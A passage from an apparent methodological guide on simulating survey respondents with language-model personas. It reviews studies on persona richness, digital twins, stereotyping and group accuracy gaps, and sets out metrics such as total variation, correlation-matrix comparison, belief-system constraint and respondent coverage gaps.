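Richer personas restored some variety in the answers as well as improving accuracy. With Claude Opus 5.5, the standard deviation of answers was 70% of the human figure for demographic personas and 87% for personas with both interview and survey answers. With GPT-4o, however, demographic personas already had 94% of the human spread, and adding self-reports did not increase it. Builders therefore have to measure flattening separately for each model.

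### What the interviews contributed

When the team deleted a random 80% of the questions and answers from each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three quarters of the interview's accuracy advantage over demographics. Bullet-point summaries kept 91% of that advantage, so it comes mostly from what people said rather than how they said it. An interview a fifth as long, at 24 minutes, might do worse than the deletion result implies, because random deletion leaves fragments from every part of a long conversation, including things that people mentioned only after they had warmed up.

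To find out how the model used the transcripts, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of them and mark whether each survey answer was stated or implied. On average, a transcript stated the answers to 10.5% of the questions and stated or implied the answers to 41.4%. An answer was implied if, for example, the person had been on disability benefits for 17 years and so presumably had no supervisor. Transcripts stated or implied about 70% of the answers on facts and behaviour, but only about a quarter of those on political, social and moral attitudes.

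Accuracy followed the same pattern, with interviews doing better than survey answers on background, work, religion and well-being, and worse on attitudes. Interview personas beat demographic ones by about five points even on questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, so retrieval and simple inference don't fully explain their advantage.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

A simulation can be accurate on average but still work badly for some people. Park and colleagues measured this disparity by subtracting the accuracy for the worst-predicted group from the accuracy for the best-predicted group.

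The gap between political ideology groups was 7.9 points with demographic personas, 4.5 with survey answers, and 5.2 with survey answers and interviews combined. Participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between these groups, so little of the gap with both sources can be attributed to the model. Interviews alone gave a gap of 6.9 points, which was not reliably smaller than the gap with demographic personas. Combining both sources also cut the gap by education from 6.9 to 2.7 points and by income from 3.7 to 2.6, but widened the gap by religious attendance from 2.7 to 3.9.

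For race, the latest analysis contradicts what the project first reported. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park explained that interviews capture people's idiosyncrasies, so models fall back on race-based generalisations less often. But in the latest analysis, the racial gap was 1.8 points larger with interviews than with demographics. All the racial gaps were small, at most 3.6 points, but it isn't safe to assume that models will treat racial groups more evenly when given interviews.

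### The same idea on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 members of the panel behind the Twin-2K-500 dataset, who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The studies covered subjects from hiring algorithms and luxury goods to misinformation. The team put the same questions to each person's digital twin, which was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with all of the person's earlier answers in the prompt.

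Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The correlation is calculated across people for each question, and shows whether people who score high have twins who also score high.

| Material in the persona | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
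|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model a person's five hundred answers did not reliably make its predictions more accurate than giving it demographics alone, but it did improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers. Peng and colleagues explain this with two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only demographics might predict 3 for both, while digital twins built from all the answers might give 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the two people are now in the right order. Such a simulation can help to decide whom to approach first, but it is no better than demographics at predicting what each person thinks.

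The team named five distortions in the twins' answers:

- Insufficient individuation: answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes, and twins were closer to the model with no persona than to their own humans.
- Stereotyping: full twins resembled the demographics-only versions more than they resembled the people.
- Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
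- Ideological bias: twins trusted other people more than the humans did, and were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and online ad targeting.
- Hyper-rationality: twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, where people made mistakes.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Some of the contrast comes from how the correlations are calculated. Park and colleagues report high correlations for personality, such as 0.83 with interviews, but calculate them across traits within each person. Peng and colleagues calculate them across people, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. High within-person correlations are easy to get, because most people rate the same things higher than others, and a model that gives everybody the same sensible answers will match that pattern. On personality, demographic personas reached a within-person correlation of 0.73,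 but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from predicting the sample average for everyone.

The measures can't be the whole explanation. The earlier GPT-4o analysis also gives correlations across people for single survey questions, and many are well above 0.2. The correlation was 0.84 for political views, which the interviewer asked about directly, but only 0.24 for whether most people can be trusted and 0.11 for how rich Black Americans are.

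A better model is not the main reason either. Interviews improved on demographics by about nine points with both GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus was more accurate throughout. When Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, their best setting overall was GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, with a correlation of 0.23.

The studies differ most in how closely the persona's source material matches the test. In the 1,052-person study, the interviews covered work, religion, family and politics, as does the General Social Survey. Personality and reasoning tests are much less informative about whether someone would share a particular news article. When the 1,052-person study tested behavior further from its interviews, its results resembled those of the twins. In the economic games, no type of persona predicted people's choices better than the average choice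 did, and the richer personas had slightly larger errors (0.28 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the demographic ones (0.27).

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the 500 answers contained useful information that the language model wasn't using. They trained a conventional statistical model, XGBoost, to predict each outcome from the same answers, using other participants' real responses to the new question as training data. Even with data from 650 people, its correlation was below 0.29. More training data might have raised it, but most of the shortfall seems to come from the questionnaire rather than the language model.

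The latest analysis by Park and colleagues repeated two of these tests. Their demographic personas reproduced the failure, agreeing 75% of the time with a simulation that had no information about the person and 61% of the time with the person. Personas given interview and survey answers agreed with that simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. They also agreed with the person more often than with the demographic stereotype. Richer personas can therefore correct insufficient individuation and stereotyping on questions close to the source material, but they did not reduce hyper-rationality in the games at all.

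Three of the study's researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the paper afterwards. The latest revision is nonetheless more cautious about interviews than the first version.

### Choosing facts that bear on the question

If relevance matters more than volume, a few well-chosen answers from a person should help the model a lot, but only with questions close to them. Chuang and colleagues (2024) found something like this in *Beyond Demographics*, where giving simulated respondents a single real opinion brought their answers closer to the human ones on related topics but not on unrelated ones.

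*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving the model a person's relevant survey answers when simulating attitudes to retirement. The study used a European survey of people aged 50 and over, and simulated participants from France, Germany and Spain with two kinds of persona. The first contained seven demographic facts. The second added the rest of the person's answers, about 175 in all, on health, work, money and social life. With the demographic personas, simulated opinions clustered around the average, and the agents answered too many finance questions correctly and said "don't know" too rarely. The fuller personas had the same faults to a lesser degree.

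The same team then tried to reproduce an American finding that three things predicted how much people saved for retirement: how far ahead they thought, how much financial risk they accepted and how much they knew about retirement planning. The three also interacted in the original research, meaning that the effect of one depended on the levels of the others. Both kinds of agent reproduced the separate effects, but only those built from survey answers produced significant interactions.

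An interaction is hard to reproduce because a model can't get it by adding up one stereotype per attribute. But Garzón and colleagues built the agents for this test from the 2004 General Social Survey, so the test didn't use the European personas with their 175 answers. Some effects also differed from the human ones in size and even in direction, so "recovered" here refers more to statistical significance than to a matching result. Several of the researchers work for the insurer AXA, which has a use for such simulations.

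Another option is to describe a person's character instead of their demographics. In *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) built SCOPE, a set of 141 questions, and paid 124 Americans $50 each to spend two hours answering them. Their alternative to demographics uses personality traits and people's own accounts of who they are, but leaves out stated values because those were one of the things the team wanted to predict.

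GPT-4o predicted 35.1% of answers exactly when given only demographics, and 39.7% when given traits and identity accounts. The correlation across questions within each person rose from 0.62 to 0.66, but it was 0.45 with no persona, which confirms that it is easy to score well on this measure. The gain is modest given that each person spent two hours providing the information.

The bigger change was in how strongly demographics shaped the answers. Among the human participants, demographic similarity explained only about 1.5% of how alike two people's answers were. Demographic personas roughly doubled this influence (+101%). Adding identity accounts to the demographics cut the exaggeration to 8%, while adding traits cut it only to 76%. Removing demographics took the figure to −56%, so the simulated groups differed less than half as much as the real ones. Venkit and colleagues describe this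 as lower bias, but a simulation that hides real differences between groups is also wrong. On these figures, the best choice is to keep the demographics and add people's own accounts of themselves.

Their study also shows the risk of letting a model invent detail. In one condition, GPT-4o received a person's traits and identity account and filled in the rest of the profile itself. Exact accuracy rose to 43.4%, the highest figure they highlight for GPT-4o, so a builder who looked only at accuracy would have picked this version. But the correlation fell to 0.61, lower than when the model received only demographics. The invented detail may have pushed answers towards common options, which would increase exact matches but lose the individual's pattern of answers.

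Libraries of wholly invented people, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron personas, provide millions of profiles at almost no cost. On 441 questions from SimBench, a collection of social and behavioural tests, personas built from SCOPE's real participants did better than Nemotron's, and adding SCOPE material improved the Nemotron personas. Because a model wrote the invented biographies, they can hardly add information about people that it didn't already have, even though their fluency makes a simulated population look diverse.

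### A rule of choice

The first step is to identify the question the simulation has to answer and check whether anyone has already asked it. If you only need the overall percentage of people who give each answer, an existing survey is probably better than any persona. About 7% of the answers in the 2022 General Social Survey would have had to change to match the participants' answers in the 1,052-person study, compared with 11% for personas with both interview and survey answers and 24% for demographic personas.

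If the question is new but you can put it to a couple of hundred people, doing so makes more sense than building detailed personas. After learning from 180 real answers to the same question, XGBoost ordered people about as well as the digital twins did, and it matched their accuracy with about 75. Detailed personas make more sense when you expect to ask the same simulated people many questions you can't yet foresee.

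In that case, the best place to start is with survey answers close to the subject. For the city considering a congestion charge, twenty questions about commuting, car ownership, local taxes and air quality should be more useful than a life story. An interview helps if the later questions will range widely or depend on circumstances that a questionnaire would miss. Demographics belong in the persona too, but they aren't enough on their own to support claims about individuals. The next step is to compare the persona with three simpler alternatives on held-back questions: the most common answer, the model with no persona, and the model with demographics only. If the detailed persona doesn't clearly beat all three, the extra data isn't worth collecting.

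Privacy is another reason for the same choice. A two-hour life story can identify someone even after software has replaced every name, and Park and colleagues warned their participants of this. They also told them that researchers would build models to simulate how they might behave, that future models might infer more from the same data, and that they could withdraw for 25 years. The team has released neither the interviews nor the agents built from them, and the consent terms allow only academic use. This protects participants but makes the results harder to check. Peng and colleagues, whose own dataset of survey answers is public, criticised the study for that.

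Survey answers predicted as well as interviews, so a builder who can't protect two-hour transcripts loses little accuracy by not collecting them. With either source, builders should ask for separate consent to simulation, because agreeing to answer questions doesn't include agreeing to have a simulated double that others can question indefinitely. Park, quoted by Stanford HAI, compares an agent to a person's genomic data and argues that it should belong to that person. Builders should also say who may question the agent and for how long, and delete both the agent and the data if the person withdraws. They should rule out using an agent to make decisions about the person it represents, because even the best personas in the 1,052-person study got more than a quarter of participants' answers wrong.

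## Scoring answers one question at a time

The natural way to test simulated respondents is to compare their answers with human answers, one question at a time. Researchers mostly either count how many individual answers the simulation got right or measure how far its toplines are from the human toplines, and a stereotyped population can do well on either score.

### Matches and distances

For N people, the share of answers matched is

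accuracy = (people whose simulated answer is the same as their recorded answer) / N.

If a simulation picks the recorded answer for 62 of 100 residents, its accuracy is 62%.

A common measure of the distance between toplines is total variation:

TV = ½ × Σ |hₖ − mₖ|, summed over the possible answers k,

where hₖ is the share of humans who give answer k and mₖ is the simulated share. Suppose the city asks residents about its congestion charge and gets these results:

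| | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| Simulated residents | 56% | 43% | 1% |

The total variation is ½ × (8 + 1 + 9) = 9 points, so nine in every hundred simulated answers would have to change to match the residents'. The sum is halved because it counts each changed answer twice, once in the option it leaves and once in the option it joins.

The city could also report the error as 8 points (for the share in support), 6 points (averaged over the three answers) or 7 points (for supporters' lead over opponents, which is 13 points instead of 6). All four figures are correct, so you can't compare error sizes from two studies until you know how each team calculated them.

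In the earlier example of a 70% majority, giving everyone the most common answer raised accuracy but put the topline at 100%. A simulation can also have a perfect topline and poor accuracy. If six of ten residents favour the charge and four oppose it, a simulation could get all four opponents and four of the six supporters wrong. It would still show six in favour and four against, but it would match only two of the ten residents.

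Verasight, a company that surveys people online, ran into a milder version of this in 2025, when it had language models answer for 1,500 American adults it had just polled. The simulated figure for Donald Trump's approval was off by only about four points. But *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the model gave the opposite answer for about 20% of the people who disapproved of him. If 55% of the sample disapproved, those errors alone would have raised his simulated approval by 11 points, so errors in the other direction must have offset them.

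### How a perfect model can tie with a crude one

A deeper problem with matching is that people don't always have a fixed answer to a question. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) treats a recorded answer as one draw from the range of answers the person might have given.

Suppose a resident, when asked about the charge, would say "support" 50% of the time, "oppose" 30% and "don't know" 20%. A perfect model gives exactly those probabilities, while a crude model says "support" every time. Wang, Chen and Wen analyse a definition of accuracy in which the researcher checks whether each model's most probable answer matches the recorded one. Both models' most probable answer is "support", so over many such residents they both score 50%.

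Total variation separates them. The perfect model's error is 0, and the crude model's is

½ × (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.2|) = 0.5.

In general, the crude model's error is 1 minus the probability of the most common answer. With five equally likely answers, the error would be 0.8, and the models would still have the same accuracy.

If the simulation draws its answers at random from the model's probabilities, the perfect model scores lower than the crude one, just as random draws scored lower with the 70% majority. The perfect model matches 38% of recorded answers (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) and the crude model matches 50%, so a builder who chose on accuracy would reject the perfect model. Normalised accuracy gives the same ranking, because it divides both scores by the same figure.

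Wang, Chen and Wen also describe a case in which accuracy ranks a worse model above the perfect one, even without random draws. If the resident happened to say "oppose" on the day, a model that always outputs "oppose" gets full marks and the perfect model gets none, although the "oppose" model's error is 0.7. In a large test with many residents like this one, "oppose" matches only 30% of the time, so the perfect model scores higher. However, its tie with the crude model remains no matter how many people the test includes.

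How much this matters depends on the question. Wang, Chen and Wen measure how open a question is by its normalised entropy,

s = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K,

where pₖ is the probability of answer k and K is the number of options. It is 0 when a person would always give the same answer and 1 when every answer is equally likely. For the resident above it is 0.94. They prove that, with three or more options, a model that always gives one answer has a total variation error of at least (s log K − log 2) / log(K − 1). Here that comes to 0.49, just below the crude model's actual error. So accuracy is a reasonable score for whether someone owns a car, where s is close to 0, and a poor one for most opinions.

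The range of answers one person might give is hard to measure because people remember their earlier answers when asked again. Wang, Chen and Wen had 193 people divide "probability balls" among the options of 100 survey questions, according to how likely they were to choose each one. Before any further training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an average total variation error of 0.57 against these distributions. The balls record people's guesses about what they might say, which could differ from what they would say on another day, and the method would not suit routine surveys. For most purposes, the practical substitute is to compare the spread of answers among people with similar profiles, though this mixes real differences between people with each person's own inconsistency.

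### Plausible averages, exaggerated groups

Toplines avoid the problem of single answers because they compare the share of simulated people who gave an answer with the share of real people who did. But they hide other errors, as a group of political scientists showed. In 2023 the group had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, thirty times each. The personas included ideology, party and interest in politics as well as demographics. The model rated 16 groups and parties, such as Muslims and Republicans, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

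Every average rating fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the order from most to least liked group was largely right. That is a loose test, though, because one standard deviation here was roughly 20 points. When the researchers split the results by party, the simulated partisans were often 10 to 20 points more extreme than the real ones. Simulated Democrats, for example, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

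The ratings also varied too little, which has practical consequences for anyone who uses a simulation to plan a survey. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the gap between how warmly partisans rate their own side and the other side has grown since 2012. To have a 99% chance of detecting the change, the number of people needed is about

n = ((1.96 + 2.33) × standard deviation / change)².

In the human data, the change was 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, so a study would need about 300 people to detect it. The simulated data had a larger change (12.5) and a smaller standard deviation (16.1), which puts the required sample at about 30, so a researcher who trusted the simulation would interview about a tenth of the people needed.

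The same team used regressions to estimate how each attribute in the persona related to the ratings. In 48% of cases the simulated relationship differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different answers in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had updated the model in between.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but its faults persist in newer simulations. Pew's September 2026 tests, mentioned earlier, compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls and found exaggerated group differences, near-unanimous answers and large errors about Republicans and Black adults. Smith reports that the twins also poorly estimated the overall public mood, though such estimates are the easiest claims a simulation can make.

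Over-determination could produce both exaggerated differences and near-unanimity. If a model always gives the typical answer for a profile, then on a question where 65% of every group says yes, all the simulated respondents say yes, and the topline is wrong by 35 points. On a question where 60% of one party and 40% of the other say yes, everyone in the first simulated party says yes and everyone in the second says no, but the topline is still exactly right if the parties are the same size. The model's average topline error therefore depends heavily on which questions the tester picked.

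Pew Research Center's work depends on interviewing people, and Verasight sells human surveys, so both have a reason to be pleased when simulations fail. But their findings agree with academic work. Several months before its own test, Pew cited studies in which AI estimates stereotyped groups, represented Republicans less well and understated disagreement.

Verasight's 2025 test asked about Trump's approval, which party people would vote for in elections to Congress, and a housing rules question too new for polls on it to be in the models' training data. On the first two questions, the models' overall results were off from the human results by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model, according to a Verasight passage quoted by the statistics blog FlowingData. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, but it rose to 15 for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump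 and 30 for some small groups.

Some of the measured error for small groups comes from sampling error in the human survey. In a sample of 1,500, a group that makes up 2% of the population has about 30 members, and the margin of error on their answers is about plus or minus 18 points. A 30-point gap between the model and the survey is still too large to blame on chance alone, but it is not a precise measure of the model's error.

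### Where simulated answers came close

Toplines on familiar political questions are often accurate. Two human surveys of 1,500 people can easily differ by three or four points on the same question, so a four-point error on Trump's approval is not much worse than the difference between two polls. Verasight's digital twins later came within 2.1 points on Trump's approval, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer questions. This is probably because the models had trained on years of published approval ratings. If so, the good score is little help in judging their answers to new questions.

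In a Chilean opinion survey, models matched more than 90% of people's answers to questions about trust. They also scored above 0.90 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted "distrust" answers that are right, for example) and recall (the share of real "distrust" answers that the model finds). Scores this high are impressive only when opinion is divided. If 90% of people distrust an institution, a model that answers "distrust" for everyone matches 90% of answers and has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.95.

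The strongest favourable result comes from consumer research. Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs took 57 surveys in which about 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy a personal-care product, and asked language models to answer as similar customers. When the team asked for a number from 1 to 5, the spread of ratings was unrealistic. So the team had the models reply in words, then used software to measure how close each reply was in meaning to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. An enthusiastic but hesitant reply might count mostly as a 4 and partly as a 3 or a 5.

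With this method, the simulated ratings reached about 90% of human retest reliability. This figure measures agreement on the average ratings of products, not on individual people's ratings. It is the correlation between the simulated and human averages across products, divided by the correlation expected between the human surveys and a repeat of them. If the human surveys correlated with their repeats at 0.8, for example, the simulated averages would correlate with the human ones at about 0.72.

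A correlation isn't affected by an error that all the products share, so a simulation that rated everything half a point too high would score just as well. The team therefore also compared the shares of simulated and human customers whose ratings fell at or below each point on the scale. The largest gap was typically under 15 percentage points.

This supports the useful but fairly narrow claim that a company with forty ideas for a new toothpaste could use simulated customers to decide which ten to test on people first. The result doesn't show how many people would buy the toothpaste, which groups would like it, or whether the method would work for a product unlike anything already on sale. Both organisations would benefit if the method succeeded. Anyone who copies the method should settle the wording of the reference statements before looking at the human ratings, because rewording them afterwards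 is an easy way to raise the score.

Training a model on real survey answers can also help it predict individuals' answers. The online research summary *synthetic respondents* lists a 2024 study in which Kim and Lee trained a model on answers to the General Social Survey. They measured how often the model ranked a random person who gave a particular answer above a random person who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.87 on questions in the training data and 0.73 on questions that weren't. A builder who tested only on questions from the training data would therefore overestimate how well the model predicts answers to new ones.

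A good score on single questions generally justifies using the simulation for more questions of the same kind, about the same population and with the same version of the model. This holds only if the builder didn't use the test questions to choose the prompt. A score that measures topline distance supports claims only about toplines.

### The least you should check

Some checks need no human data. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes three cheap ones:

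- The answer for an "average" person should lie between the answers for the groups that make up the population. If simulated Democrats give a policy 70 out of 100 and simulated Republicans give it 40, an average of 80 makes no sense.
- Results should stay much the same when the company that makes the model releases a minor update.
- Differences between groups should fit what people who know the subject already expect.

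A simulation built from stereotypes will easily pass a check by experts who believe the same stereotypes. Stability can also be misleading. Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research centre's blog post on the study, reports that the simulated samples became good at reproducing their own results but not equally good at reproducing people's. Instability is still a bad sign. When other researchers changed only the order of the facts in their personas, some topline results moved by ten points or more.

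Once you have human answers, it helps to break the overall result down by group. The breakdown should give the largest error as well as the average, along with the number of real people in each group, since even 100 people give a margin of error of about 10 points. It should also cover uncommon combinations, such as Black Republicans, if you have enough people in them, because models do markedly worse on these than on the typical member of either group.

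The next step is to compare the spread of answers within groups as well as overall, because exaggerated differences between groups can make up for missing variety inside them. Suppose real members of two equally sized parties give average ratings of 60 and 40, with a standard deviation of 20 inside each party. The overall standard deviation is about 22. If a simulation gives averages of 71 and 29, with a standard deviation of 8 inside each party, its overall standard deviation is also about 22.

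"Don't know" answers and mistakes should be checked separately. About 3% of the people in Verasight's poll said they didn't know, and the models almost never gave that answer. The prompt should offer that option whenever the human survey did, and the comparison should include those answers instead of recalculating the shares without them. The survey should also include a few factual questions that many people get wrong. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested tended to show too much knowledge, and simulated residents who all understand how the congestion charge works are a poor guide to how the public will react to it. The comparison should also cover who makes the mistakes, because a model told to get 30% of answers wrong may spread the errors evenly over everyone.

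Last, compare the simulation with something trivial. For individual answers, the baseline is the commonest answer, or the commonest answer within each person's party. For toplines, it is the latest published figure on the same subject. One way to express the comparison is

skill = 1 − (simulation's error / baseline's error),

which is 1 for a perfect simulation, 0 for one no better than the baseline and negative for one that is worse. In 14 races for the US Senate in 2026, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, and polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. (Both are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.) The skill is 1 − 8.3 / 6.4, or about −0.3. A polling average is a demanding baseline, but it costs nothing to look up.

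A new question has no published figure, so the fairest baseline is a very small survey. A random sample of 100 residents, if they all reply, is typically off by about 4 points on an evenly divided question. A sample of ten is typically off by about 13 points, roughly the largest error Verasight's digital twins made on newer questions.

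## Testing whether answers fit together as people's do

Researchers usually want to know more than how many people hold an opinion. They also want to know what else those people think, whether one attitude helps explain another, and how many voters would accept two policies together. This depends on how people's answers to different questions are related, which a simulation can get wrong even when the overall percentages for every question are right.

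Even a simple index depends on how strongly answers correlate. Suppose the city averages ten questions into a score for how strongly residents favour driving. If each answer has a standard deviation of 1 and any two answers correlate at r, the variance of the score is (1 + 9r) / 10. If r is 0.2 among real residents and 0.6 among simulated ones, the standard deviation of the score is 0.53 and 0.80 respectively. The simulated city therefore has far more people who are strongly for or against driving. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of an index's internal consistency, equals 10r / (1 + 9r) here and rises from 0.71 for real residents to 0.94 for simulated ones. A researcher who piloted the questionnaire on simulated residents would think it much more reliable than it is.

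Errors like these lead to false findings. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models fill in a 68-item questionnaire that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered about change at work, engagement and performance. Seven indirect effects, in which one attitude would influence another through a third, were absent among the employees, but four of them were statistically significant in the simulated data. A prediction model trained on simulated answers and tested on real employees had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Training on human answers gave 0.28.

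Three tests can catch such failures: comparing correlation matrices, measuring constraint, and comparing whole respondents.

### Comparing correlation matrices

The most direct test is to compute the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, separately for the humans and the simulated respondents, and compare the two tables. A hundred questions give 4,950 pairs, so researchers summarise the comparison. They can measure whether the same pairs have relatively high correlations in both tables (the pattern) and how far apart the correlations are (the size).

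Comparing a simulation's correlations between questions with those among people requires both the correlation between the two sets and the root-mean-square error. If three pairs of questions correlate at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 among people and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the simulation, the pattern matches perfectly, with a correlation of 1 between the two sets. But the root-mean-square error is 0.43, which is larger than any of the human correlations.

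Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, used both summaries to compare two ways of making a small model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, answer as a member of a group. One was persona prompting, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model, each fine-tuned by other researchers on posts from a Reddit forum for one group, such as AskAGerman or AskConservatives. The team simulated ten groups' answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, religious and political values.

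| | Distance from human toplines (0 is best) | Match in pattern (1 is best) | Error in size (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.198 | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human data, shuffled to remove the correlations | – | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two halves of the human data | – | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The fine-tuned model did better than persona prompting on toplines but worse on the pattern of correlations, so a builder who chose on toplines would improve that score and worsen the other. The difference grew when the team combined the questions into 12 topics. Persona prompting then scored 0.240 for pattern, while the fine-tuned model scored −0.018, no better than shuffled data.

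This result is only weak support for personas, though. Their correlations differed more in size from the human ones on single questions than the fine-tuned models' did, and the pattern of correlations from both methods was much closer to shuffled data than to real data. The persona prompt also told the model to answer as closely as possible to what someone from the group was likely to say, which more or less asks for a stereotype. Williams and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the fine-tuned versions diverge because each was trained separately, whereas persona prompting uses one model for every group.

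These correlations also can't show how answers go together within a group, such as among Germans. Williams and colleagues sampled every answer independently, so no simulated respondent answered the whole survey. They averaged the answers to each question within each of the ten groups and correlated the averages, which shows only whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another.

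Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, showed that a simulation can get a high pattern score even when its answers to different questions are unrelated within each group. They tested a generator that uses no language model and draws each answer separately from the human topline for the relevant group. It scored 0.994 on American data from the World Values Survey, and two halves of the human data scored 0.995 against each other.

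In the earlier example of a hundred people, the humans and the population with separately drawn answers had the same party averages, so the correlation across those averages was 1 for both. Among individuals, the correlation was 0.2 for the humans and 0.04 for the other population. A score that uses only group averages would be the same for both populations.

Kumagae and Kaneko prove more generally that the score does not change when the answers to each question are shuffled separately among the members of a group. Real survey data shuffled in this way would score a perfect 1 against the original, even though hardly any of the shuffled respondents would correspond to a real person.

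The proof suggests checking any measure of joint structure by shuffling the answers within groups and recalculating the measure. If the result stays the same, the measure can't support a claim about how answers go together within groups. A low score on such a measure is still informative. Llama 3.3 scored only 0.67 and Qwen3.5-9B 0.55, so these models got even the relationships between group averages wrong.

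Many simulations are designed in a way that leaves answers within a group uncorrelated. If a hundred simulated respondents share one demographic persona, and the software asks each question in a separate call, nothing connects a respondent's answers to one another. Separate calls are right for measuring how strongly a persona controls an answer. But a simulation that has to reproduce correlations between answers needs personas that differ between individuals, each respondent's earlier answers in the prompt, or the whole questionnaire in one call.

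### Measuring constraint

Correlation matrices show where a simulation goes wrong, but a builder may also want a single number for how closely opinions are linked overall. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) used two measures of this property, called constraint, to compare 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions.

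Both measures start from a matrix of polychoric correlations, which treat ordered answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" as rough measurements of a continuous opinion. One measure is the share of the variance explained by the first principal component, the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation between people. In American data, this component often resembles a left–right scale. The other measure, effective dependence, uses the matrix's determinant, which is 1 when the answers are unrelated and 0 when at least one answer follows exactly from the others.

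With two questions and ordinary correlations, the first component's share is (1 + |r|) / 2 and the determinant is 1 − r². For the three populations of a hundred people, this gives:

| Population | Correlation | Share of first component | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.2 | 60% | 0.96 |
| Stereotyped | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Random answers | 0 | 50% | 1 |

Barrie and Cerina found substantially higher constraint in the simulated respondents than in the humans. They then recalculated it after allowing for the attributes in the persona, which shows how much of the constraint comes from demographics. This reduced constraint far more in the 28 models than in the humans. In the example, likewise, removing the differences between parties leaves four fifths of the association among the humans but none in the stereotyped population. Over-determination would produce this pattern, since a persona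 that fixes every answer also ties the answers to one another.

The models' opinions were also too one-dimensional. Barrie and Cerina found that the leading dimension was more prominent than in the human answers and that secondary dimensions were missing. The models are most likely to leave out people who combine positions that don't usually go together, such as wanting both higher taxes on the rich and stricter limits on abortion. A party looking for voters it could win over would want to find these people.

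Other data show the same pattern. Suchecki and Florès found about half as many effective dimensions in simulated European attitudes as in real ones. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected to one another, and that ideological consistency is concentrated among the politically engaged. If he is right, a simulation whose opinions are too tightly correlated makes the whole population look like its most politically engaged members.

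A simulation can match the human level of constraint and still have the wrong structure. Random noise in the answers lowers every correlation, so a noisy simulation of ideologues could match the human level by accident. A simulation could also produce correlations of the right strength between the wrong opinions.

### Comparing whole respondents

Kumagae and Kaneko's own test compares respondents' full sets of answers, rather than summarising opinions by single questions or pairs of questions. It treats each set as one point and checks whether every real person has a simulated respondent nearby.

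The distance between two respondents is the average of their differences on each question, each measured from 0 to 1. Suppose two respondents answer 2 and 4 on a five-point scale (a difference of 0.5), give the same rating on a second question (0) and name different religions (1). The distance between them is 0.5.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. For each human, find the nearest simulated respondent and record the distance.
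2. Take the 95th percentile of these distances. Only the worst-covered 5% of people are further than this from any simulated respondent.
3. Do the same among the humans, using the distance from each person to the nearest other person.
4. Divide the figure from step 2 by the figure from step 3.

The result is the respondent coverage gap:

coverage gap = d₉₅(human → nearest simulated) / d₉₅(human → nearest other human)

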